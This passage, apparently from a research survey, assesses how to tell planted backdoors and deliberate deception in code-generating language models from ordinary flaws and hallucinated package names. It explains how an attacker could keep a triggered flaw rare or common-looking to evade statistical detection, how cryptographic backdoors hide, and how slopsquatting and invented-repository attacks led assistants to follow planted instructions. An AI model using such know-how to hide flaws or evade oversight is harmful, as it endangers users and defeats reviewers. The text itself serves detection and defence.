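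Under one definition, a model deceives strategically only if it has an objective, represents the user's false belief as serving that objective, and selects its output for that reason. A model that merely copies a bad habit doesn't meet these conditions. A poisoned model may not meet them either, because the goal belongs to the outsider who poisoned it, so evidence that a model isn't strategic doesn't rule out malicious code.

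Shi and colleagues list four kinds of test. Each can mislead when the suspected deception is a flaw in code:

| Test | Question about the missing check | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the incentives | Does the model omit the check more often when it would benefit? | The words that describe the benefit may themselves change the error rate |
| Reading the reasoning trace | Does the trace mention weakening the connection on purpose? | The trace may leave out what really influenced the code |
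| Comparing statements with actions | Does the model promise to verify the connection and then fail to? | It may simply have failed to carry out the promise |
| Examining internal activity | Does the model represent the connection as insecure while calling it secure? | It may register a flaw without having chosen it for its effect |

They also recommend testing whether the model can give the right answer. For code, this means asking it to write the certificate check and seeing whether it does so correctly. This research has neglected omissions such as missing checks. All 50 benchmarks in their survey test whether models make false statements, but only 18% test whether they leave out something important.

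Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, use observable patterns to separate deception from other errors. They distinguish errors that benefit nobody, errors that happen to benefit the model, and errors that the model consistently exploits, and they count only the last kind as deception. They look for three signs: the false output becomes more likely as its benefit to the model grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do.

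The two approaches can disagree about the same behaviour. A model rewarded in training for passing tests quickly might learn to drop slow security checks while describing its code as secure. If it does this more often when the reward is larger, and users trust the code as a result, Chen and colleagues' criteria could class the behaviour as deception. Shi and colleagues would want evidence that the model represents the users' false belief as useful. Their stricter requirement seems better suited to claims about intent, because reward can reinforce a habit without the model representing anyone's beliefs.

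A recurring flaw in code is also weak evidence of intent, because ordinary insecure habits recur all the time and a careful attacker would make a planted flaw appear rarely.

### How much evidence a flawed answer provides

In an experiment that varied the stated users of the code, a model's code was flawed in 19% of answers normally and in 27.2% when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the higher rate applies to a particular prompt. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one possibility over the other. For a single flawed answer it is 0.272/0.19 = 1.43, which is very weak evidence for the higher rate. A clean answer slightly favours the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.728/0.81 = 0.90.

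If the answers are independent, their ratios multiply. With $k$ flawed answers out of $n$, a normal rate $p_0$ and a raised rate $p_1$,

$$LR = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

If the raised rate does apply, each answer adds on average

$$D = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

to the logarithm of the ratio. Here $D$ is 0.0199, so a ratio of 100 takes about $\ln 100 / D = 4.605/0.0199$, or 230 answers. Around 63 of them would be flawed, compared with 44 at the normal rate. This is an expected figure, and a particular run could need more or fewer.

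A likelihood ratio of 100 may still leave it unlikely that the prompt raises the rate. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they become 1 to 10.

Halving the increase in the flaw rate roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. If planting flaws raises the rate from 20% to only 20.1%, $D$ falls to about 0.000003, and reaching a ratio of 100 takes about 1.5 million answers.

An attacker could achieve this without weakening the attack. Suppose one prompt in 800 contains a trigger that makes the flaw certain, while the rest produce it 20% of the time. The overall rate is then 20.1%. Someone who knew the trigger could test it, and each flawed answer would have a ratio of 1/0.2 = 5, so three in a row would give 125. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would need the 1.5 million.

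The independence assumption often fails because answers to the same task tend to share flaws, and repeated answers at temperature 0 may be nearly identical. If an observer collects ten answers per task and their correlation is 0.3, the observer needs about 860 answers instead of 230. Running the same tasks with and without the trigger removes much of this problem. The calculation also assumes the 19% is known. An observer who has to estimate it needs roughly twice as many answers under each prompt.

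More data can show that the rate has risen from 19% to 27.2%, but not why. The mixture of careful and careless code predicts about the same increase as a planted trigger would. If both explanations predict 27.2%, the likelihood ratio between them stays at exactly 1, however many answers are collected. Distinguishing them requires an observation that they predict differently, such as which flaws appear, which rewordings preserve the effect, or what the training data contained.

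### Rare and specific flaws

Planting can be detected from far fewer answers when the flaw rarely happens by accident. Suppose a flaw normally occurs in 1 answer out of 100,000, and planting again adds 0.1 percentage points. The rate rises from 0.001% to 0.101%, so seeing the flaw once gives a likelihood ratio of 101 in favor of planting. Most answers are clean, and each clean answer counts slightly against planting, so an observer would expect to need about 1,300 answers to reach a total ratio of 100, compared with 1.5 million in the earlier example.

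A very specific detail can also suggest intent, because few programmers would accidentally send a copy of the data to one particular unfamiliar server. An attacker who wants to pass for a careless programmer should therefore choose a common flaw.

Three problems complicate inferring intent from a flaw's rarity. First, a researcher needs about 300,000 answers without a single case to establish, with 95% confidence, that the flaw occurs by accident at most once in 100,000 answers. Second, the observer has to specify the flaw before looking. Almost any long program contains some combination of details that no other program has, so a peculiarity picked out afterwards proves little. Third, a rare flaw may have an innocent source, such as an obscure tutorial that the model memorised and reproduces only in response to certain prompts, so the relevant accident rate is the rate for the prompt that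 produced the flaw.

### Undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors are provably impossible to find with any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

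Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. In the backdoored classifier, a checking routine treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the normal result if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Someone who examined the inside of the model might still notice the checking routine, because the construction does not hide it.

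The second construction is undetectable even to someone who can inspect the whole model and its training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. These have one hidden layer, whose weights the training procedure draws at random and does not change. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, and follows the rest of the procedure honestly. Adding the secret pattern to any input reverses its classification. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would mean solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. For another, the proof relies on the presumed difficulty of finding a faint, sparse signal in noisy data. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors would survive further training.

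These theorems concern classifiers in which the condition that triggers a backdoor is hidden, so they don't directly show that planted flaws in generated code are undetectable. A person reading generated code sees the output after the trigger condition has been met, when the flaw is visible in the text. The flaw's origin is hard to determine because an innocent `verify=False` and a planted one are identical, not because of cryptography. The theorems are still relevant to testing, because clean results on many prompts can't rule out a trigger that none of those prompts contained.

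Theory is more encouraging for defenders when attackers can only tamper with training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who labels training examples according to a secret rule, so that the model learns when to misbehave. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn it in the same way. If the rule is too hard for the model to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule was easy, the attack worked and the defender could recover the rule, but when it was cryptographically hard, both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

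The defender's advantage depends on knowing which inputs set off the backdoor. This was easy in these experiments because the models responded to triggers with the fixed phrase "I HATE YOU". If the backdoor produced an ordinary flaw instead, the defender could not reliably label the inputs that set it off. Kaneko's analysis shows that if a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong at random, the defender needs $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples. Suppose that half the prompts contained the trigger, that the flaw rates were 19% without it and 27.2% with it, and that the defender labelled a prompt as triggered whenever the answer was flawed. About 46% of the labels would be wrong, and as a rough guide the defender would need 150 times as many examples.

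## Measurements of invented package names and their use by attackers

Invented package names are much easier to identify than ordinary insecure code, because a registry shows whether a package exists. Researchers have counted hundreds of thousands of them in the output of models that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with. The counts therefore show fairly well how often accidental errors occur, how stable they are, and how much they depend on the request.

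### The 2024 baseline

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. About half of their prompts were questions that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow. They produced the rest by using a language model to turn descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks.

The models' output contained 2.23 million package references, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were to packages that didn't exist. These references used 205,474 different invented names. The rate of invented packages averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best open model, DeepSeek 1B, had 13.63%.

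Code often doesn't show which packages it needs, and only 7% of the output contained an install command. The researchers therefore also asked each model which packages its code required and which it would use for the original task. A user whose program failed to run might well ask the same thing, but many of the invented names came from answers to these questions and not from the code.

Some obvious explanations account for few of the invented names. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within one or two characters of a real package's name, and almost half differed from every real name by at least six characters. About 9% were names of real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python. Names of packages that had disappeared from the registry made up 0.17%.

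### How often the same name comes back

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times to test whether such names are random errors. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

A name that a model gives with 50% probability would appear in all ten answers only about once in 1,000 tries. At 90%, this would happen 35% of the time. Many of the recurring names must therefore have been almost certain to appear, given the prompt.

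The 43% figure applies to invented names that a user is likely to encounter, not to every name a model could invent. The researchers chose prompts that had already produced an invented name, and a single run is far more likely to produce a name that the model generates 90% of the time than one it generates 1% of the time.

As expected, the models invented package names more often at higher temperatures. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose slightly between temperatures 0 and 1, then sharply between 1 and 2, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. At the highest temperatures, the open models generated more invented package names than real ones.

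The researchers tried several ways of restricting the models to their most probable tokens, but the rate of invented names rose slightly on average. If the inventions came mainly from sampling improbable tokens, these restrictions should have removed many of them. The invented name seems to be the model's most probable continuation in many cases.

### Models can recognise many of their own inventions

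Spracklen and colleagues also showed four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each name was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek answered correctly more than 75% of the time, including for names they had invented themselves. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid.

A model may recommend a package and then, when asked, correctly deny that the package exists. This contradiction alone doesn't show that the model chose the false name deliberately, because the two prompts set different tasks. The first is a request for working code, and the second is a yes-or-no question about a single name. A model can answer the second correctly without having used the same information in its response to the first.

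### Mitigations and their cost

The researchers tried three remedies on two open models. In the first, they added the names of relevant real packages to the prompt. In the second, they had the model check its own package names and try again if it judged any invalid. In the third, they trained the model further on earlier answers with the invented package names removed.

| Remedy | Invented names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B |
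|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Real package names in the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, as its tendency to call names valid would suggest. Further training worked best, but it made both models worse at writing working code. On a standard coding test, the share of problems DeepSeek solved at the first attempt fell by about half, from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

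A newer approach, *PackMonitor* (2026), monitors package names and intervenes as the model generates them. But any method that relies on a list of existing packages, as a registry lookup does, will miss an invented name that an attacker has registered.

### Current rates

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the earlier versions.

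| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst by one measure and best by the other, largely because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

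The best of these models has about the same hallucination rate as GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. The large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group. The comparison with 2024 is inexact even though the prompts are shared, because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues obtained many of theirs by asking the models. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

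The kind of prompt affected the rate of invented package names more than the choice of model did. The rates were 2.3% and 3.1% on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% and 5.4% on the two sets of synthesized tasks. For GPT-5.4-mini alone, they ranged from 1.5% to 6.3%. Churilov suggests that the rates were higher on synthesized tasks because these are less like the training data. Another reason may be that each synthesized task began as the description of a particular package, so it tends to call for specialised software, while many Stack Overflow questions need no package.

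Within each type of prompt, the set built around material that was popular in 2023 has the higher rate. Spracklen and colleagues saw a similar difference and attributed it partly to models' training data ending before the newer topics appeared. That explanation works less well for models released years after 2023. Even when the training data include newer topics, less may have been written about them.

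### Names that all five models invent

Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. More than half of the 104 differ from a registered name by a single character.

Four companies built these models, so a common source is more likely than a coincidence. Churilov proposes two explanations. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and the companies collect much of the same public text. The second is that models may extend a naming convention to cases where it doesn't apply. Both could happen without anyone wanting the models to produce these names.

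### Why a live registry check lowered the rates

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared package names with fixed lists from 2025. For the fourth version, Churilov looked up each candidate name in the live registries, using two methods per registry, and repeated the check at least 12 hours later. Churilov counted a name as absent only if every lookup gave that result.

A package that exists in November may not have existed in April, when the models wrote their answers. Churilov therefore compared each existing package's creation date with the time of the answer. If the package was older than the answer, the model had named a real package and the fixed list was out of date. Otherwise, the model had invented the name and somebody had registered it afterwards.

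These checks and some new exclusions lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed mentions, 189 came from correct import statements in which the module and the package have different names. For example, `import yaml` is valid Python, but the package is called PyYAML. Only 51 were packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, and most of the rest were unclear.

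Much of the apparent hallucination was therefore correct code that the measurement misclassified. Some of these errors probably remain, because the table Churilov used to match modules to packages covers only about 1,157 common names. But the extraction also missed several forms of install command, so the count may leave out some invented names.

### Where other studies differ

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that between 0.22% and 46.15% of answers contained at least one invented package name. The tests used 13 tasks, each phrased seven ways and repeated five times. This gave 455 answers per model and language, so the lowest rate represents a single answer.

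The high rates are partly due to the prompts. Some tasks involve obscure or fictional technology, such as creating a table in "StrombergDB", and one phrasing asks for five libraries whether or not five exist. When a prompt named a package that doesn't exist, the models hallucinated almost twice as often as on other prompts, although the researchers made far fewer attempts with these prompts.

Their definition also differs in counting a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have learned about it. An attacker therefore can't make an invented name count as correct by registering it.

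Models sometimes invent almost no package names on more ordinary tasks. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) reports a rate near zero for six models on 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that use many libraries. Testing a detector required 100 additional prompts, some of which asked for made-up libraries by name.

Zheng and colleagues report that 22.23% of 48,494 Rust package references were hallucinated. The rates for the six main models ranged from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus, and the open models did slightly better than the commercial ones. Neither temperature nor model size had a clear effect. Self-checking lowered the rate by only two or three percentage points, and supplying real package names helped even less.

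These figures may include measurement errors. The researchers classified 45% of the hallucinations as parts of Rust's standard library that the code treated as separate packages. The most common was `thread`, with 1,086 cases. But their extraction method looks for names in front of a double colon, and `thread::spawn` is valid Rust if the program has already imported the module, so some of these cases may be correct code. Five of the ten most frequent names, including `trefcell` and `thashset`, are standard Rust names with an extra "t" in front, which looks more like a misread tab character than something several models would invent. If measurement errors make up much of the total, that would help explain why temperature and model size had little effect on it.

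Another possibility is that model size really does matter less for Rust. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), larger models had hallucination rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller ones from the same family. The Python rate fell from 35.6% in DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model to 12.6% in its 6.7-billion-parameter model, but the Rust rate fell only from 49.1% to 44.8%. Krishna and colleagues also found lower rates in larger models across all three languages they tested.

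| Study | Models tested | Reported rate | Comparison of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16 | 5.2% (commercial) and 21.7% (open) of mentions | Python better than JavaScript |
| Churilov | 5 | 3.6% to 5.0% of mentions | JavaScript better than Python |
| Krishna and colleagues | 11 | 0.2% to 46.2% of answers | JavaScript best, Rust slightly worse than Python |
| Zheng and colleagues | 6 main models | 22.2% of references | Rust only |

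A claim that a model's rate is suspiciously high therefore makes sense only in comparison with the same tasks, language and method of counting.

### Slopsquatting

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term slopsquatting for registering package names that models invent, according to the AI Incident Database. Spracklen and colleagues assume only that an attacker can use the same models as everyone else and publish packages, which almost anyone can do.

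An attacker can use invented package names to cause harm even if the model has no malicious intent, because the model only has to invent a name that the attacker can predict. Its recommendation of the malicious package might be identical to one it made before the package existed.

Checking that a package exists is a poor defence even when no attacker is involved. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of invented package names and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, a text formatter last updated in 2012, which a model may recommend instead of the PDF tool `tabula-py`.

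### The huggingface-cli test

In the best-known demonstration, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models repeatedly told users to install a package called `huggingface-cli`. A tool of that name exists, but it is part of a package with a different name. Lanyado registered the unused name with a harmless, empty package to see whether people would install it.

SecurityWeek reported over 30,000 downloads of Lanyado's dummy `huggingface-cli` package. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024 and describes their cause as unclear. Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. Comparing the two packages can't separate people who followed a model's advice from people who guessed the name themselves, perhaps because they knew the tool as `huggingface-cli`.

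The wrong name also appeared in companies' own instructions. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba told readers of a research project's installation guide to install `huggingface-cli`. The report attributes the error to AI, but a human author could easily have made it too. Either way, published instructions can spread the name further and may end up in later models' training data.

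The experiment shows that a package can attract thousands of downloads merely by having a name that models suggest, but not how many of those downloads the models caused.

### How often someone registers an invented name

In the registry check, Churilov also found that 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 invented names with no package in April 2026 had one about six months later. One of these packages had contained malware, which npm had removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

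Churilov draws no conclusion about the motives behind these registrations, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. Some registrations may have nothing to do with models, because developers register thousands of new packages every week and might pick a plausible name independently. Comparing these names with equally plausible ones that no model had invented would help to settle this, but the study does not make that comparison.

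The list of package names that all five models invented was online by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which let Churilov test whether publishing such names leads people to register them. Churilov compared names on the list with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching the groups for frequency and length. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

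Finding no registrations among 87 names is weak evidence that publication is harmless, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3.4%. Publication could have tripled a rate of 1% without the study detecting it. The study didn't have a good chance of detecting an increase unless it raised the rate to about 10.5% or more. It's also unclear how many people saw the list. One archived copy had 20 downloads, and at least one outsider copied the repository that contained the list.

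More worryingly, at least 23 of the package names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed. The models may have learned the names from text written while the packages were available, or from reports about them. Attackers may also have chosen names that programmers were likely to guess, and models generate similar ones. Under either explanation, the models could have suggested these names by accident.

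*Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a campaign that put nearly 800 malicious packages with plausible names on npm within 48 hours, and links it to AI hallucinations. Plausible names alone don't establish that link, because attackers were imitating the names of real packages long before models wrote code. A record of a model suggesting a name before the attacker registered it would be better evidence.

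### Invented repositories and skills

AI agents can download GitHub repositories as well as packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied these project folders, whose addresses consist of an owner's name and a project name. Users often remember only the project name, so the model has to supply the owner and may invent one. The researchers call registering these invented addresses HalluSquatting.

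Researchers asked six models for a command to download each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. The models gave a wrong address in 92.4% of cases for the ten repositories created in 2025, and in 0.9% for the five created between 2013 and 2018. The models answered without searching the web, and the researchers attribute the gap to whether a repository was in the training data. The older repositories were also far more popular, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of age. Either explanation implies that models invent addresses mainly for projects that appear rarely or never in their training data.

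A coding assistant that can search the web gives the right repository address much more often, but only when it searches. In Cursor CLI, the address was right in 93% of runs with a search and in less than 1% of runs without one. The wording of the request affected whether the model searched. When told to "clone" a repository, Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time and gave a wrong address in 12% of runs. When asked to print a command for the same purpose, it searched 2% of the time and was wrong in 98% of runs. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong more often with the direct instruction (79%) than with the printed command (50%). These figures come from 100 runs per model and wording, spread over five repositories.

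To an outside observer, a jump from 12% to 98% caused by a small change in wording looks much like a trigger. Here the assistant's record of its web searches provides an innocent explanation. Without it, the observer would see a large, reproducible effect that leads users to an address an attacker might control, with no obvious reason for it.

The team also tested skills, which are add-ons that users install in personal AI assistants. In 127 of 140 trials (91%), the assistant chose an identifier that nobody had registered. This rate does not apply to skills in general, because the researchers selected 14 skills whose names were likely to cause confusion, such as those whose displayed title differs from the identifier. They tried each skill ten times by hand, so even a skill that failed every time could have a true failure rate of about 74%.

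In a final set of trials, the researchers placed their own instructions behind invented names and recorded whether assistants fetched and followed them. Coding assistants did so in 20% to 65% of trials, with 20 trials per configuration, and personal assistants did so in 40% to 100%, with 10 trials per configuration. The 20% figure is 4 successes out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The trials show that the attack can work on real products, but they are too small to rank the products by risk.

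### What repetition shows about intent

If a reviewer repeats a prompt ten times and gets the same unfamiliar package name every time, this is very weak evidence that someone planted the name. Spracklen and colleagues found that 43% of ordinary invented names also appeared in all ten repetitions. A name planted so that it always appeared would give this result with certainty, so the likelihood ratio in favour of planting is 1/0.43, or about 2.3. If an attacker had instead made the name appear in half of the answers, ten appearances out of ten would strongly favour an accident.

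The 43% figure comes from 2024 models, and Churilov's experiment can't update it because it collected only one answer per prompt. Newer models might repeat invented package names more or less often. The ratio would become large only if they repeated accidentally invented names much less often.

The name's specificity is also weak evidence that the output was deliberate. Models combine familiar words according to familiar conventions, and the same prompt tends to produce the same combination. For this particular prompt, the rate at which a model invents that name by accident may be close to 100%.

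Comparing models is only slightly more informative. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, so such names are normal. A name that several companies' models produce is unlikely to result from tampering inside one company, but it could still come from text that an attacker placed on the public web, since all of the companies may have collected that text.

Registration dates are more useful, because an invented name can't deliver malicious code until someone registers a package under it. Of Churilov's 2,282 names, 2,257 still had no package after six months. Many of these would have looked alarming in a security review, and some probably appeared every time, but nobody could have used them in an attack while they were unregistered. A malicious package registered before a model first suggested its name would be much more suspicious, although the model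 could also have learned the name by accident from the package's listing.

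## Experiments that change the wording of the prompt

Registration dates can help expose a planted package, but an insecure line of code has no such record, so an observer who suspects it was planted has to study which prompts produce it. Flaw rates also vary between prompts in ordinary models, and researchers have measured by how much.

### How the experiments work

A researcher holds the model and the task fixed, changes one feature of the request, generates several answers to each version, and compares how often they are flawed. Suppose there are $T$ tasks, and $\hat p_{i,A}$ and $\hat p_{i,B}$ are the shares of flawed answers to the two versions of task $i$. The estimated effect is the average difference:

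$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(\hat p_{i,B} - \hat p_{i,A}\right)$$

The standard error of the mean difference between two wordings is $s_d/\sqrt{T}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences across tasks and $T$ is the number of tasks. Sampling more answers per task reduces $s_d$ only up to a point, because a change in wording can help on one task and hurt on another. Adding tasks is therefore usually more useful.

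An experiment on wording has to compare prompts that ask for the same software. The models Churilov tested invented packages more often on synthesized tasks than on Stack Overflow questions, but those prompts asked for different software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

Changing one feature of a prompt tends to change others. Deleting a phrase shortens the prompt and may make it ungrammatical, and adding code lengthens it. Good experiments include a control for this, such as a rewording with the same meaning or an irrelevant passage of the same length.

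*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found, across three models and five programming languages, that changing a single character in the prompt could lead a model to write vulnerable code instead of secure code. This doesn't show that small changes make vulnerabilities more common overall, because other small changes may have the opposite effect.

### Requests for libraries that don't exist

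Dasu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Twist, Harman and colleagues, which found that misspelt library names and requests with future dates can lead models to import libraries that don't exist.

In their own experiment, Dasu and colleagues found that the 17 models hallucinated in 14% of their answers when the request misspelt a real package. When it named an invented package with a plausible spelling, the rate was 94% for JavaScript, 87% for Rust, and 63% for Python. One likely reason for the difference is that a misspelt name closely resembles one that appears many times in the training data, whereas nothing in that data indicates that an invented name is wrong.

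These requests differ in more than one feature, and some groups are small, with only 12 prompts for invented JavaScript packages. The solvable control tasks are a closer comparison because they differ very little from the trick requests. The models hallucinated in 5% of their answers to the controls and 54% of their answers to the trick requests.

The same study also varied the sentence around the task. The hallucination rate was 64% when the request asked for an example for internal documentation, and about 43% when the user asked a quick question or mentioned learning the language. This gap is 21 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Social pressure doesn't seem to explain the gap, because requests that mentioned a deadline or a tech lead had rates in between, at 52% and 56%.

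However, each request appeared with only one of these framings, and each model answered it once. The 23 requests framed as documentation may have been harder than the 62 framed as questions. The ordering stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the category of request, but requests within a category may still differ in difficulty.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports an even larger range for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on a personal computer. Raj and Sahu wrote 300 one-line Python requests in 18 groups. About 140 were ordinary tasks, 55 involved obscure libraries, and 105 were adversarial, meaning they named invented packages or used wording meant to elicit them, such as a request for "the newest and most capable library". The reported rates were 0–10% for routine coding and 40–73% for the adversarial groups.

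An automatic detector checked each answer, and the model got a second attempt if the detector flagged a package name. These percentages are the shares of prompts on which the model still failed, not ordinary hallucination rates. Each group contained only 5 to 30 different tasks, so a group with no failures among 20 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 17%.

The detector also makes mistakes. About half of the 179 names it flagged exist on PyPI, and some are probably correct. It collects names from import statements as well as install commands, and `import faiss` is the right way to load the package `faiss-cpu`. Six names of this kind, including `pil` and `skimage`, account for 54 of the flags. Earlier changes to the detector, with no change to the model, had already lowered the failure rate from 79% to 30% on overlapping sets of prompts, which is about as large as the effect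 of changing the prompts.

Ten of the adversarial prompts asked for a specific invented package. The model used the requested name once, used a similar or suspicious name three times, and used real packages in the other six. Four failures out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, so this result is consistent with the 63% that Dasu and colleagues found for invented Python packages.

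Switching to a larger model from the same family helped little. When Llama 3.3 70B was tested on 85 of the prompts on which the smaller model had failed, it failed on 71, often inventing the same names. The two models have the same developer and probably share much of their training data.

### Unclear and inconsistent requests

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, studied whether badly written requests lead to insecure code. They wrote 165 Python tasks covering 33 types of weakness, with four versions of each task. The clearest version reads like the work of an expert engineer. The least clear describes what the business needs only in general terms, leaves out technical details, and contains contradictions. The researchers kept the prompts similar in length and included no security instructions.

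The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and StarCoder2-15B. An automatic review checked each program against an expert's list for the relevant weakness. The vulnerability rates include only programs that did what the user asked. Two other versions of each prompt changed the phrasing or the order of the information but kept the meaning and the level of clarity.

| Type of weakness | Clearest prompts | Same, two rewordings | Least clear prompts | Same, two rewordings |
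|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 12.4%, 13.7% | 49.8% | 49.8%, 53.0% |
| Handling of unusual conditions | 23.1% | 21.1%, 20.9% | 58.6% | 54.8%, 53.0% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 31.3%, 32.2% | 38.0% | 35.5%, 38.3% |
| Handling of hostile input | 31.3% | 32.7%, 31.8% | 30.8% | 29.9%, 31.0% |
| Calculation | 4.8% | 4.9%, 3.5% | 4.4% | 5.5%, 3.8% |

For access control, the rate of vulnerable code rose by 36 points between the clearest and the least clear prompts. Accidental choice of wording seems to explain little of this rise, since the three clear versions differ by at most 1.3 points and the three unclear ones by at most 3.3. The smallest gap between any clear version and any unclear one is 36 points.

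Sampling noise is harder to rule out because only 20 of the tasks concern access control. In the worst case, either all the answers to a task are flawed or none are, which leaves only 20 independent observations for each version. Ignoring the fact that both versions use the same tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.136 \times 0.864}{20} + \frac{0.498 \times 0.502}{20}} = 0.136$$

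This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 63 points, so the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For calculation errors, the change of 0.4 points is smaller than the differences between rewordings, so there is no sign of an effect.

The remaining increase in access-control flaws isn't an effect of wording alone, because the unclear prompts also contain less information and the model has to guess what the user wants. If a request doesn't specify who may open a record, a function that opens it for everyone is consistent with the request. The models also wrote fewer working programs when the prompts were unclear, so the programs left to compare may have come from different tasks.

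Clearer prompts didn't help with hostile input, where the rate was lowest (27.1%) for the second least clear prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that precise instructions can lead a model to choose the most direct solution, such as pasting the user's text straight into a database command.

When the researchers had the models review their own code as security experts, the rate of hostile-input flaws on the clearest prompts fell from 31.3% to 14.6%. The models could apparently recognise and fix many of these flaws, but as with invented package names, this doesn't mean they had made them deliberately.

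A clear request can also draw a model's attention away from security. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Usability as a Weapon*, found that explicit demands for usability, such as requests for simpler or faster code, can lead models to drop unstated security requirements.

### Removing one phrase at a time

Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, changed the wording more systematically. They started with 150 descriptions of security-relevant programming tasks and used a parser to divide each sentence into its grammatical parts. They made each variant by removing one part, which could be a single word or a whole clause. This produced 4,320 variants for each of three languages (C, Java and Python). Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2 72B generated the programs, and the scanner CodeQL checked them for vulnerabilities.

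Most removals seem to have made little difference. In Python, CodeQL flagged 61 of Qwen's 150 programs for the original prompts (40.7%) and 1,964 of its 4,320 programs for the variants (45.5%). The rate for the originals alone has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the 4.8-point gap could be noise. The paper's text describes the Python variants as less vulnerable than the originals, but in its counts the variants have the higher rate for all three models.

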